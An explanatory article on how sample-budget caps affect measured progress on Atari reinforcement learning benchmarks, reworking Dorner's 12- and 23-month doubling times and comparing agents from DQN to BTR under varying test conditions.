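# How sample-budget caps change measured progress on reinforcement learning benchmarks

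## What is a sample budget, and how is progress on Atari measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. The agent takes an action, the environment responds with a new situation and sometimes a reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Each exchange is called an environment step. A sample is the record of one step: the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. An agent's sample budget is the number of steps it uses to learn one task.

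Researchers often compare reinforcement learning agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Scores have risen enormously, but so have sample budgets, the largest of which grew several hundredfold between 2015 and 2020. A new record may therefore come from a better algorithm or only from letting the agent play for longer. Capping every agent's budget at the same level helps separate the two. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that the best median Atari score doubled about every 12 months with no cap and about every 23 months with a cap of 200 million frames per game.

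### How an agent learns a game

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) explains the problem using Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A person playing for the first time already knows how balls bounce, but the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that Kumaran, Hassabis and their colleagues built at Google DeepMind, started without that knowledge. It had the pixels on the screen, a set of available actions and the score.

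In February 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, set out the procedure. A neural network takes in the last four images and produces one number for each action, an estimate of the reward still to come if the agent takes that action now. Usually the agent picks the action with the highest number. Now and then it picks at random, because otherwise it would never find out what the other actions do. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards a target:

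$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *Q(s′, a′)* is the network's estimate for action *a′* in the new situation *s′*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 5. The agent moves left, gains 1 point, and arrives in a position where the highest estimate for any action is 6. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the estimate for "left" rises slightly from 5 toward 6.4. Early in training, nearly all these estimates are useless, and it takes many steps for real rewards to correct them. On Breakout, the agent eventually learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce behind it and knock out bricks from the back.

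DQN stores its samples in memory and trains on random draws from them, so one sample can serve many updates. This reuse takes computing time but uses none of the sample budget. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, an agent that got much more training from each sample. SimPLe learned to predict the game's next images and rewards, then practised in that simulated game for 15.2 million steps, while taking about 100,000 steps in the real one. A sample budget limits only an agent's experience in the real game, so two agents with equal budgets may differ widely in how much computation they use.

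### Why samples are cheap in a simulator

An Atari emulator can run far faster than the console did, and many copies can run at once. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a training run of 200 million frames took about a week on a single graphics processor. Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, cut the time for a run of that length from 25 hours to 9 on one desktop graphics card. Dorner cites a system that produced a billion frames of DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments, for about $25.

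A robot has no fast-forward. The game time in 200 million frames comes to more than five weeks of continuous motion, during which parts wear out and somebody has to put the machine back on its feet. This is why Dorner treats the sample budget as economically important. Progress on game benchmarks need not carry over to physical machines unless agents learn from fewer samples, or simulators become accurate enough for what an agent learns there to work outside. (The second route cuts against caps, to some extent. Where a good simulator exists, another billion frames may be a perfectly sensible way to get a better agent, and a cap leaves that gain out.)

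### The Arcade Learning Environment and its scores

The standard testbed is the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on an open-source Atari emulator. It turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem with a common interface. The agent sees a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high and chooses among 18 joystick inputs (nine stick positions, with or without the button). Its reward is usually the change in the game's score. The emulator runs at 60 frames per second in real time and up to 6,000 at full speed.

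Bellemare and colleagues reported results on 55 games. Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* added eight more, making the set of 57 that most later work uses. The agent learns each game separately and from scratch, with the same algorithm and settings for every game.

Raw scores do not compare across games. Pong runs from −21 to 21, while Chopper Command goes up to 999,900, as Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, points out, so a plain average would mostly measure Chopper Command. Researchers instead use the human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%:

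$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On Bank Heist, Daley and Amato list 14.2 points for random play, 734.4 for the human and 429.7 for DQN. DQN beats random play by 415.5 points and the human beats it by 720.2, so DQN's human-normalized score is 57.7%.

The 100% mark is a convention, and arguably a low one. Mnih and colleagues based it on one tester, who played under controlled conditions with the sound off, and they counted anything above 75% as broadly human-level. Fan argues that this understates what people can do and would rescale every game by the human world record. The choice of scale can change how agents rank. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model, has a much higher median than the agent GDI-H³ on the usual scale but a lower one on the world-record scale.

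Researchers then combine the 57 percentages into one score. The mean is very sensitive to a few games where machines score extremely high; Mnih and colleagues needed an axis running to 4,500% to chart DQN's results. If one game rises from 200% to 5,900%, the 57-game mean rises by 100 percentage points. The median, the 29th of the 57 scores in order, does not change if that game was already in the upper half.

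The mean and median can also rank agents differently. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares several descendants of DQN on 57 games. One, which trains more often on the samples its network predicted worst, has a mean of 434.6% and a median of 123.7%. Another, which estimates the value of a position separately from the value of each action, has a mean of 373.1% and a median of 151.5%. DQN has a mean of 227.9% and a median of 79.1%.

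Most trend studies of Atari would be hard to read if they used the mean, and Dorner uses the median. Fan objects that a developer can raise the median by tuning for the games near the middle, and recommends reporting both the mean and the median. The median also hardly changes when agents improve on the lowest-scoring games. DeepMind's Agent57 made this kind of progress in 2020, when it passed the human baseline on all 57 games, including the few where earlier agents had made no progress.

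Test conditions also affect scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports that DQN's median on the original 49 games is 93.5% when each test begins with a short random wait and lasts up to five minutes, but 47.5% when play starts from positions in a human expert's game and runs up to half an hour. A record series, the best published result at each date under stated conditions, therefore has to keep the games and the test fixed as well as the budget.

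### Steps, frames and game time

Bellemare and colleagues originally measured training in episodes, an episode being one game from start to finish, and gave each agent 5,000 of them. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that better players survive longer in many games, so an agent that learns quickly also gets more training data, which widens its lead. Counting frames avoids this by giving every agent the same amount of data.

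A frame is one image from the emulator, a sixtieth of a second of game time. Agents usually hold each action for four frames, so one environment step is four frames.

| Environment steps | Frames | Game time | Where the figure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 72,000 | 20 minutes | a short session for a human player |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | about 1.9 hours | the cap in the Atari 100k benchmark |
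| 50 million | 200 million | about 38.6 days | DQN's budget for each game |
| 22.5 billion | 90 billion | about 47.6 years | the largest budget in Dorner's survey |

Even specialists can easily get the units wrong. Dorner gives "38.6 hours" for 200 million frames, but the correct unit is days. Mnih and colleagues say their main training runs lasted 50 million frames, which matches everyone else's 200 million only if they counted one frame per action. Some agents hold an action for five frames instead of four, so Machado and colleagues ask authors to include the skipped frames in the count.

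### Where the two caps came from

DQN trained for 200 million frames, and later authors kept that budget so that they could compare their scores with DQN's, as Machado and colleagues describe. Nobody seems to have chosen the number on principle. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still trains for 50 million steps (200 million frames) on each of the 57 games. Fan argues that researchers should be required to keep to this budget and aim for the best result within it, because record-setting agents had been reaching their final scores by using ever more data.

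Kaiser and colleagues chose the much lower cap of 100,000 steps because people learn these games in minutes, while some of the best agents of the time needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps. The cap allows about two hours of play, which is roughly comparable to a human's experience and one five-hundredth of DQN's. They tested SimPLe on 26 games, and the Atari 100k benchmark uses the same cap and number of games.

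### Two ways to read a learning curve

A learning curve plots an agent's score against the number of samples it has used. Typically the curve starts near the level of random play, climbs steeply and then flattens. Machado and colleagues report scores at four points in training for two agents on the shooting game Beam Rider. DQN averages 694 points at 10 million frames, 4,552 at 50 million, 4,977 at 100 million and 5,701 at 200 million. An older kind of agent, which applies a linear formula to hand-designed image features, starts higher but flattens sooner, averaging 1,149, 1,851, 2,116 and 2,232 at the same four points.

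One way to read the plot is to fix the number of samples and compare scores along a vertical line. The linear agent leads DQN by 455 points at 10 million frames, but DQN has more than twice its score at 200 million. Similarly, across all 60 games in the study, DQN did better than the linear agent on fewer than a fifth at 10 million frames and was about level with it at 100 million. So the cap affects which algorithm looks like progress, as well as how much progress there appears to be.

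The other reading fixes a score and counts the samples each agent needs to reach it, which corresponds to a horizontal line across the learning curves. Dorner defines sample efficiency this way, as 1/*S*, where *S* is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. On Beam Rider, the linear agent is more efficient at 1,000 points because it passes that score within the first 10 million frames and DQN does not. DQN is more efficient at 2,000 points because it gets there before 50 million frames and the linear agent takes longer.

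Dorner prefers the horizontal reading because its unit is easy to interpret. An algorithm that needs half the samples is twice as efficient on any task, whereas it is unclear whether a human-normalised score of 200% is twice as good as 100% in any meaningful sense. But this reading requires the full training curve, and authors often publish only the final score. Dorner could not obtain training curves for MuZero, and some highly cited papers don't include any.

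Machado and colleagues had proposed a remedy. Authors should report the average score over the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, and release the full curve where they can. Anyone could then compare agents at a lower budget without training them again. The proposal also deals with a flattering custom in which authors save the best version of an agent that turned up during training and report its score, which hides any later collapse. Collapses do occur, and more samples do not reliably mean a higher score: DQN did best at 200 million frames on only 35 of the 60 games. (With five runs per game, some of that is surely noise.)

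### Doubling time

Studies of progress usually summarise a record series by its doubling time, the number of months a fitted exponential trend takes to double. If a quantity grows from *a* to *b* in *t* months, then

$$\text{doubling time} = t \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (b/a)}$$

A record that goes from 50% to 200% in 24 months has doubled twice, so its doubling time is 12 months. Over four years, a 12-month doubling time multiplies a score by 16, compared with a little over 4 for a 23-month doubling time.

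The doubling time depends on whether sample efficiency or score is being measured. Suppose that, two years after DQN, a new agent followed exactly DQN's learning curve on Beam Rider, but four times as fast. It would reach 5,701 points after 50 million frames instead of 200 million. Its sample efficiency at that score would be four times DQN's, a doubling time of 12 months. Under a cap of 50 million frames, however, the score would have risen by only a quarter, from 4,552 to 5,701, a doubling time of about 74 months.

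## How much slower does progress look when every agent gets 200 million frames?

Progress looks about half as fast with the 200-million-frame cap, if Dorner's doubling times of 12 months without it and 23 months with it are right. Each rate is based on only a handful of published scores, and recalculating the rates from those scores gives about the same numbers through the end of 2019. But the uncapped rate depends heavily on a couple of results from 2018. Researchers have also changed how they test agents so much since 2021 that the two series can't simply be extended.

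### How Dorner collected the scores

Dorner used scores that other researchers had published rather than training any agents, because reinforcement learning results are hard to reproduce and rerunning some twenty algorithms on 57 games each would have been a very large project.

Dorner began the search with papers already familiar from working in the field. Dorner then searched Google Scholar for papers citing the Arcade Learning Environment or the first major deep learning result on it, and checked the first 30 results sorted by relevance. Dorner repeated that search for papers since 2019 and since 2020, because a recent record-setting paper might not yet have enough citations to rank highly. Finally, whenever a paper on the list quoted a comparable score from another paper, Dorner added that paper too, and continued until nothing new turned up.

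For Atari this produced 22 results, from DQN in February 2015 to Agent57 in 2020. Dorner dated each by the first version of the paper that contained the score, usually a preprint. This choice matters because conference publication can come a year after the preprint, and the whole series spans less than five years. All the scores come from tests that begin with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, so that an agent can't do well by memorising one fixed sequence of moves. One sentence in the appendix both excludes three further results, PGQ, FRODO and C-Trace DQN, from the score comparison and includes them, presumably by mistake.

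Dorner acknowledges that the collection may be incomplete, because there was no central archive of reinforcement learning results and papers that reported no median had to be excluded. The search was also more likely to find recent non-record results than old ones, but this bias is harmless here because missing those results doesn't change the records. A missing record could change the slope noticeably, since each series has so few points.

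Dorner chose the median partly to include as many papers as possible, since they reported it more often than any other summary of all 57 games. The other reason was that a few extreme games can strongly affect the mean. Fan gives the example of Go-Explore, an agent designed for games where rewards are hard to find. It beat Agent57 and R2D2 on the mean but failed at many ordinary games, including Breakout and Boxing.

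### The two record series

Dorner fitted one exponential trend to the record scores among all results and another to the record scores among results at 200 million frames, counting a score as a record only if it beat every earlier score in the same set. This comparison needs only an agent's final score, so it could include MuZero even though its training curves were missing.

The fits gave 12 months and 23 months. DQN appeared in February 2015 and MuZero in November 2019, 57 months later, and over that time the two rates imply very different growth:

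$$2^{57/12} \approx 27 \qquad\qquad 2^{57/23} \approx 5.6$$

DQN's median score was 79%. The uncapped trend multiplies that by 27, which gives about 2,130%, close to MuZero's final record of 2,041%. The trend at 200 million frames multiplies it by 5.6, which gives about 440%, well below the 731% scored by the best agent at that budget in November 2019. That agent was MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero designed to learn from less data.

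The 23-month figure may be wrong. Dorner calls the slopes "fairly uncertain" because there are so few points, especially in the uncapped series. Dorner also plots the records without listing them, so the obvious way to check the figure is to rebuild both series from the papers that reported the scores.

Most of the data for this comparison comes from two papers. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero and compared it with earlier agents at large and small sample budgets. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) collected the published medians at 200 million frames. Their scores for Rainbow and LASER agree. The scores for DQN and the dueling network come from the 2015 paper on dueling networks.

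| First published | Agent | Median at 200 million frames | Median with a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | DQN | 79% | |
| November 2015 | Dueling network | 151.5% | |
| October 2017 | Rainbow | 231% | |
| March 2018 | Ape-X | | 434% (22.8 billion frames) |
| May 2018 | Meta-gradient | 287% | |
| September 2018 | R2D2 | | 1,921% (37.5 billion frames) |
| September 2019 | LASER | 431% | |
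| November 2019 | MuZero Reanalyze | 731% | |
| November 2019 | MuZero | | 2,041% (20 billion frames) |

Rainbow combines six earlier improvements to DQN. The meta-gradient agent adjusts two of its learning settings as it trains, and LASER mixes fresh experience with stored experience in every update. Ape-X and R2D2 run many copies of the game in parallel, which let them process tens of billions of frames in five days. MuZero Reanalyze uses its latest network to plan again from each stored position, which gives old samples new and better training targets.

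### Refitting the capped series

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of the score against time. The usual way to fit that line is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. For the six scores at 200 million frames, the fitted line has a doubling time of 21.5 months, close to Dorner's 23.

Other agents set records between DQN and Rainbow, including Double DQN in September 2015 and C51 in July 2017. (C51 was the first of a family of agents that predict a range of possible future rewards rather than an average.) The list in Hessel and colleagues includes neither, but their exact scores hardly affect the doubling time. Each record must lie above the one before it and below the one after it, so Double DQN has to fall between 79% and 151.5%, and C51 between 151.5% and 231%. Any scores within those limits give a doubling time between 20 and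 23 months.

UNREAL, a 2016 agent, narrowly missed the capped series because it used 250 million frames. Its median of 250% was higher than Rainbow's a year later, but its developers tuned its settings separately for each game. Including UNREAL would displace Rainbow as a record and bring the doubling time to about 22 months, so loosening the cap slightly would not change the conclusion.

The quicker method, a line through the first and last points, gives a noticeably different answer:

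$$57 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (731/79)} \approx 17.8 \text{ months}$$

The line joining the first and last scores is steeper than the least-squares line because the first score is below the trend and the last is above it. DQN scored 79% in February 2015, when the fitted line is at 90%, and MuZero Reanalyze scored 731% in November 2019, when the line is at about 560%. The dueling network scored above the trend early on (151.5% against 120%) and LASER scored below it late (431% against about 525%), and both results flatten the fitted line.

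The result depends heavily on the last point. LASER appeared in September 2019, and MuZero Reanalyze followed two months later with a score 70% higher. A line from DQN to LASER gives 22.5 months, while a line from DQN to MuZero Reanalyze gives 17.8. Adding MuZero Reanalyze changes the least-squares estimate less, from 24.6 months to 21.5.

Neither method is simply the correct one, because they answer different questions.

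The line through the endpoints shows how much the record grew between two dates, while the fitted line shows the steady rate that best matches the whole history and is less affected by one late jump. Joining the endpoints of the uncapped series, 79% and 2,041%, gives a doubling time of 12.1 months, which makes capped progress about two-thirds as fast as uncapped progress, rather than half as fast, the headline figure.

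### How firm is the factor of two?

The uncapped series in the table also has six points: DQN, the dueling network, Rainbow, Ape-X, R2D2 and MuZero. A least-squares fit gives a doubling time of 11.9 months, very close to Dorner's figure.

The first three of those agents trained on 200 million frames, so they belong to both series. Except for UNREAL, the two series were identical until March 2018, and the entire difference between 12 and 23 months arose over the next 20 months. Most of it came from R2D2, which more than quadrupled Ape-X's median within six months. MuZero added only 6% to R2D2's score over the following 14 months.

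R2D2's reported score also varies between papers. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, list it at 1,342% with 10 billion frames, while Schrittwieser and colleagues list 1,921% with 37.5 billion. Dorner noticed similar disagreements and used the figures from each agent's original publication. Using the lower score lengthens the uncapped doubling time only slightly, to 12.4 months.

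Based on how far the points scatter around their lines, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from about 16 to 34 months in the capped series and from about 8 to 27 months in the uncapped one. These intervals are crude because they assume that each point misses the line independently of the others, which can't be quite right for records, where every score has to exceed the last. The intervals overlap a good deal, and the uncapped one is wider relative to its centre, as Dorner's remark about the slopes suggests it would be. Uncapped progress was almost certainly faster up to 2019, since the uncapped record ended 2.8 times as high as the capped one from the same start. Twice as fast is a reasonable central estimate, with wide margins on both sides.

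### Muesli and GDI carry the capped record past 1,000%

Dorner's survey ended in 2020. In April 2021 two DeepMind papers pushed the median at 200 million frames above 1,000%.

Hessel and colleagues introduced Muesli, which, like MuZero, learns a model that predicts rewards and the value of future positions. MuZero uses its model to search many moves ahead before acting, whereas Muesli acts directly from its network and looks ahead only during training, by one step. They report a median score of 1,041%, with a standard error of 40 percentage points over two training runs.

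The other was *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021), which improved MuZero Reanalyze and reported 1,006%. The Muesli paper lists the same agent at 1,047%. This difference is about as large as the standard error, so the scores don't clearly show which of the two agents held the record that month.

Muesli's results also show how much room a cap on frames leaves for other kinds of spending. Hessel and colleagues trained three versions, all on 200 million frames:

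| Version of Muesli | Share of stored experience in each update | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 75% | 562% |
| Large network, as in MuZero | 80% | 755% |
| Large network, as in MuZero | 95% | 1,041% |

With 95% replay, the agent trains on 20 times as much data as it would with no replay, without using more of its sample budget. The increase from 755% to 1,041% came from extra replay alone. So even in the capped series, the gains come from both better algorithms and more computation.

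Generalized Data Distribution Iteration (GDI) went slightly higher again, with its stronger version, GDI-H³, reaching a median of 1,146%. A simpler version, GDI-I³, in which the two halves of the playing strategy share one network, reached 832.5%. Fan and Xiao reasoned that when samples are scarce, an agent should be selective about which ones it collects. GDI therefore keeps many ways to play, from cautious to very exploratory, and a separate component learns during training which of them currently score best and uses those more often.

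The size of this advance depends on whether scores are summarized by the median or the mean. Fan and Xiao's own recalculation puts Muesli's median at 1,077%, so GDI-H³'s median was only 6% higher. Its mean was almost four times as high, at 9,620% against 2,538%. A trend fitted to means would therefore show a much larger jump here than one fitted to medians.

### The gap narrowed up to 2021

Adding the 2021 version of MuZero Reanalyze and GDI-H³ to the six earlier scores leaves the capped trend nearly unchanged, with a doubling time between 21 and 23 months. The figure is nearer 21 if GDI is dated to 2021, when Fan already included it in his review, and nearer 23 if it is dated to the 2022 paper.

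The uncapped record seems to have stopped rising. Agent57 trained on around 100 billion frames in 2020 and reached a median of 1,933% in Fan and Xiao's table, below MuZero's 2,041%. In 2021, the improved MuZero reached 1,332% in a run on 2 billion frames. The best uncapped median was 4.5 times the best capped one in September 2019. That ratio fell to 2.8 with MuZero Reanalyze and then to 1.8 with GDI-H³.

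A fit to record-breaking results alone can't show a standstill. Without a new record, the fit gains no new points, and the doubling time stays at 12 months however long the standstill lasts. Dorner warns about this weakness when discussing sample efficiency and used a different method for those trends, but the 12- and 23-month figures for scores both come only from record-breaking results.

One remedy is to enter the standing record once for every month, so that months without progress count too. For the period up to November 2019, this strengthens the contrast, giving doubling times of 10.8 months uncapped and 25 months capped. Extending both series to December 2021, with MuZero still holding the uncapped record, gives 13.6 and 21 months. Uncapped progress is about one and a half times as fast as capped progress over the longer period, compared with more than twice as fast over the shorter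 one.

The uncapped record was flat after 2019 partly because, as Dorner observed in 2020, researchers using large sample budgets had shifted to the hardest games, where gains hardly change the median. The flat record is therefore weak evidence that larger budgets had stopped helping.

### Newer scores do not fit the old series

In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) added six improvements to Rainbow and trained the resulting agent, BTR, on 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a desktop computer. BTR's median is 469%, so plotting it after GDI-H³ would misleadingly show a fall of more than half in three years.

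BTR was meant to beat only the agents that a small laboratory could afford to run. But the test had also changed, as the lower scores of older agents in the same comparison show. Rainbow's median is 151% there, compared with 231% originally, and DQN's is 73% instead of 79%.

BTR's test covers 60 games rather than 57 and uses sticky actions, meaning the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. Machado and colleagues had recommended this to stop agents from exploiting the console's perfect predictability. Muesli and the 2021 version of MuZero also faced sticky actions, with a 25% chance of a repeat, but DQN, Rainbow and LASER earned their original scores without them. Muesli therefore took a harder test than LASER, so the capped trend up to 2021 may slightly understate the rate of progress.

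Authors also disagree about which score to report. Hessel and colleagues average the scores from the last 200 games an agent finishes before the 200-million-frame mark. Clark and colleagues evaluate BTR every million frames and report the best result for each game, which is more generous.

Part of the apparent difference between test conditions comes from comparing two versions of Rainbow. The lower score is from the Dopamine software library's compact version, which leaves out some of the original agent's parts. On five games that researchers use in place of the full benchmark to save compute, the compact version has a median of 121% and the full version 253%. On one of those games, Phoenix, the compact version scores 8,605 points and the full version 108,529.

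Telling the agent during training whenever it loses a life, rather than only when the whole game ends, can matter just as much. Authors differ on this seemingly minor setting. Clark and colleagues trained BTR both ways on the five games. Its score, averaged over the middle of the range, was 7.7 times the human level without life information and 12.2 times with it. In Q*bert it rose from 42,927 points to 130,348. They conclude that results with and without life information are not comparable at all.

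| First published | Agent at 200 million frames | Median | What to know before comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Muesli | 1,041% | 57 games, sticky actions, average of the last 200 training games |
| April 2021 | MuZero Reanalyze, improved | 1,006% or 1,047% | 57 games, sticky actions; two papers differ |
| 2021 | GDI-H³ | 1,146% | 57 games; the 2022 paper recalculates rivals' scores |
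| November 2024 | BTR | 469% | 60 games, sticky actions, best score during training |

### What the interquartile mean adds

Many recent papers have also moved from the median to the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. It uses more of the data than the median and still excludes extreme scores, but the two measures grow at different rates. From DQN to BTR, in the same table and under the same rules, the median grew by a factor of 6.4 and the interquartile mean by a factor of 9.5. Over the 117 months from February 2015 to November 2024, the median therefore doubled every 44 months on average, and the interquartile mean every 36.

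Neither figure shows how fast the best capped score rose, because stronger agents existed. Clark and colleagues list two, MEME and Dreamer-v3, with interquartile means of 9.6 times the human level, compared with 7.4 for BTR and 0.77 for DQN. MEME first appeared in September 2022. From DQN to MEME, the interquartile mean doubled about every 25 months, which looks similar to the older capped trend. But the interquartile mean grew faster than the median in the comparison above, so progress over this period would probably look slower in medians.

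*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, December 2025) adds a form of memory to BTR. BTR receives only the last four images, so it has no record of anything that left the screen earlier. The method, RISE, compresses each image once with a fixed, ready-made network, stores the result, and lets the agent use the last 160 results with little computation. At 200 million frames, RISE raised BTR's interquartile mean by 35.6%.

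Multiplying 7.4 by 1.356 does not give a valid new record of 10, because the 7.4 counts BTR's best scores during training on 60 games, while the 35.6% improvement compares final scores on 55. Clark and colleagues put the improved agent close to the strongest existing ones, with much less computing time. On these figures, the best capped score moved little between 2022 and 2025, but the computing time needed to reach it fell.

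None of these later papers reports an uncapped score to compare with the capped one, so the 2021 ratio of 1.8 is the last that can be calculated from the old medians. By then, even the line of work that had used the largest budgets had moved to smaller ones. MEME, the successor to Agent57, was designed to pass the human baseline within 200 million frames.

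## How much of the gain did unrestricted budgets buy?

Larger sample budgets account for about half of the growth in the median Atari record up to 2019 if Dorner's fitted trends are right, or about a third if one compares only the first and last scores. By 2021, comparing first and last scores put the share at less than a fifth, because agents limited to 200 million frames had matched much of the earlier gain from larger budgets. Training on billions of frames also produced the first agent to beat the human baseline on every game, but that advance did not raise the median.

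### From 200 million frames to 90 billion

Dorner found that the largest budget on Atari grew 450-fold in five years, from DQN's 200 million frames per game in February 2015 to Agent57's 90 billion in March 2020. It doubled about every seven months on average, but the growth was uneven. Rainbow still used 200 million frames in October 2017, and no one had tried more than a few hundred million by then. Five months later, Ape-X used 22.8 billion. Over the next two years, the largest budget only quadrupled.

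Ape-X made this jump by separating playing from learning. Many copies of the agent, called actors, each play their own copy of the game and send their samples to a shared memory. A single learner draws samples from it, favouring those its network predicted worst, and updates the network. The actors fetch the updated network every few seconds of game time. R2D2 and Agent57 work the same way.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes a setup with 256 actors, each with a different rate of random actions, from 40% of steps down to about one in 3,800. Each actor takes about 260 steps per second, for a total of some 66,000. The learner makes about five updates per second, each on 64 sequences of 160 steps, so it processes some 51,000 steps per second. The average step is therefore used in less than one update. Muesli, working under a cap, had to get far more training out of each sample.

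Dorner compares the training times of four agents:

| Agent | Date | Frames per game | Training time | Frames per second, relative to DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days | 1 |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 217 |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days | 356 |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours | 1,900 |

Researchers waited less for their results even though the agents played a hundred times longer. At DQN's speed, 20 billion frames would have taken two and a half years, and 90 billion nearly twelve years. The speedup came partly from using hardware better and partly from using more of it. Ape-X and R2D2 ran on hundreds of processor cores and one graphics processor, while MuZero used tens of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

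Published frame counts for Agent57 range from 78 to 100 billion. Badia and colleagues report 78 billion, the point in training at which Agent57 passed the human baseline on Skiing, the last of the 57 games. Dorner and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) both give the full budget as 90 billion. Fan and Xiao write 1E+11, apparently rounding to the nearest power of ten. With any of the three figures, the trend has a doubling time of about seven months.

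### Where the "half" comes from

In doublings per month, Dorner's rates are 1/12 for the uncapped record and 1/23 for the capped one. If the capped rate is what researchers would have achieved without extra frames, the share left for the extra frames is

$$1 - \frac{1/23}{1/12} = 1 - \frac{12}{23} \approx 48\%$$

Dorner offers this as one possible interpretation, and it inherits all the uncertainty in the two rates. The other estimates from the same records give quite different shares:

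| How the rates were estimated | Uncapped doubling time | Capped doubling time | Share left for extra frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorner's fits | 12 months | 23 months | 48% |
| Least squares on the rebuilt records | 11.9 months | 21.5 months | 45% |
| Standing record each month, to November 2019 | 10.8 months | 25 months | 57% |
| First and last records, to November 2019 | 12.1 months | 17.8 months | 32% |
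| Standing record each month, to December 2021 | 13.6 months | 21 months | 35% |

The endpoint estimate also depends heavily on the date. The share was 47% in September 2019, when LASER held the capped record. It fell to 32% two months later, after MuZero Reanalyze, and to 18% with GDI-H³.

Nothing about R2D2 or MuZero had changed in the meantime. Researchers had found ways to reach, with 200 million frames, scores that used to take billions. Ape-X and LASER are the clearest pair: Ape-X scored 434% with 22.8 billion frames, and LASER scored 431% eighteen months later with less than a hundredth as many. What the larger budget bought in that case was an early arrival. (R2D2's lead lasted longer. No capped agent had matched its 1,921% by the end of 2021.)

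All these shares depend on using a logarithmic scale, on which going from 100% to 200% counts the same as going from 1,000% to 2,000%. In percentage points, the uncapped record rose by 1,962 between DQN and MuZero and the capped record by 652, so extra frames account for two-thirds of the gain instead of one-third. A logarithmic scale is the natural choice for an exponential trend, but nobody has shown that it is the right scale for measuring how well an agent plays.

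### Why the shares don't add up

Better algorithms explain only part of the capped trend, as Muesli's gain from extra replay showed. Their share seems to have changed over time, though. The descendants of DQN that set the early capped records all used networks of the same size, so larger networks can't explain their gains.

The value of extra frames also depends on the algorithm. Dorner doubts that DQN would have improved at all with billions of frames, judging from its learning curve. If that is right, then in going from DQN at 200 million frames to MuZero at 20 billion, the share of the gain credited to frames depends on whether the budget or the algorithm changes first. If the budget grows first, DQN stays at 79%, and the whole gain comes from the change of algorithm. If the algorithm changes first, the score rises to 731%, and the larger budget then takes it to 2,041%, contributing about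 a third of the total growth on a logarithmic scale.

Both calculations are correct. Algorithm and budget multiply each other's effect, so the scores don't determine a single way to divide the credit. "Half of progress came from more samples" is therefore best read as a claim about agents that could use them. It means that if everyone had stayed at 200 million frames, the record would have grown about half as fast. Even that assumes researchers would have designed the same capped agents if the uncapped ones had never existed, which MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero from the same paper, makes doubtful.

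### What does doubling the frames buy?

The share of the gain due to larger budgets depends on how fast budgets grew. The gain from doubling the budget at a given time is a more general measure. Suppose the median score is proportional to *N*^*b*, where *N* is the number of frames. Doubling the budget then multiplies the score by 2^*b*. Dividing the difference between Dorner's growth rates for the uncapped and capped records by the growth rate of budgets, which doubled every 7 months, gives an estimate of *b*.

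$$b = \frac{1/12 - 1/23}{1/7} \approx 0.28 \qquad\qquad 2^{0.28} \approx 1.21$$

On this estimate, doubling the frames raises the median score by about 21%. But the 7-month doubling time comes from the budget of Agent57, which never held the record for median score. MuZero did hold it, and its budget was 100 times DQN's after 57 months, which means a doubling every 8.6 months. Using that rate instead raises the exponent to 0.34.

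Comparing similar agents at two budgets avoids the fitted trends altogether. MuZero scored 2,041% with 20 billion frames, and Dorner gives 731% for MuZero Reanalyze with 200 million. The game-by-game results from Schrittwieser and colleagues confirm the higher figure: River Raid, at 2,041.1%, is the middle score of the 57. Badia and colleagues list 2,381.5% for the same agent, apparently because of a slip in copying. They give MuZero 6,785,558 points on Asteroids, where the original has 678,558. The extra digit lifts Asteroids from the lower half of the games to the upper half and moves the median up one place, to Seaquest. (Beam Rider has an extra digit too, but it was already in the upper half. Correcting both also brings their mean into line with the original.)

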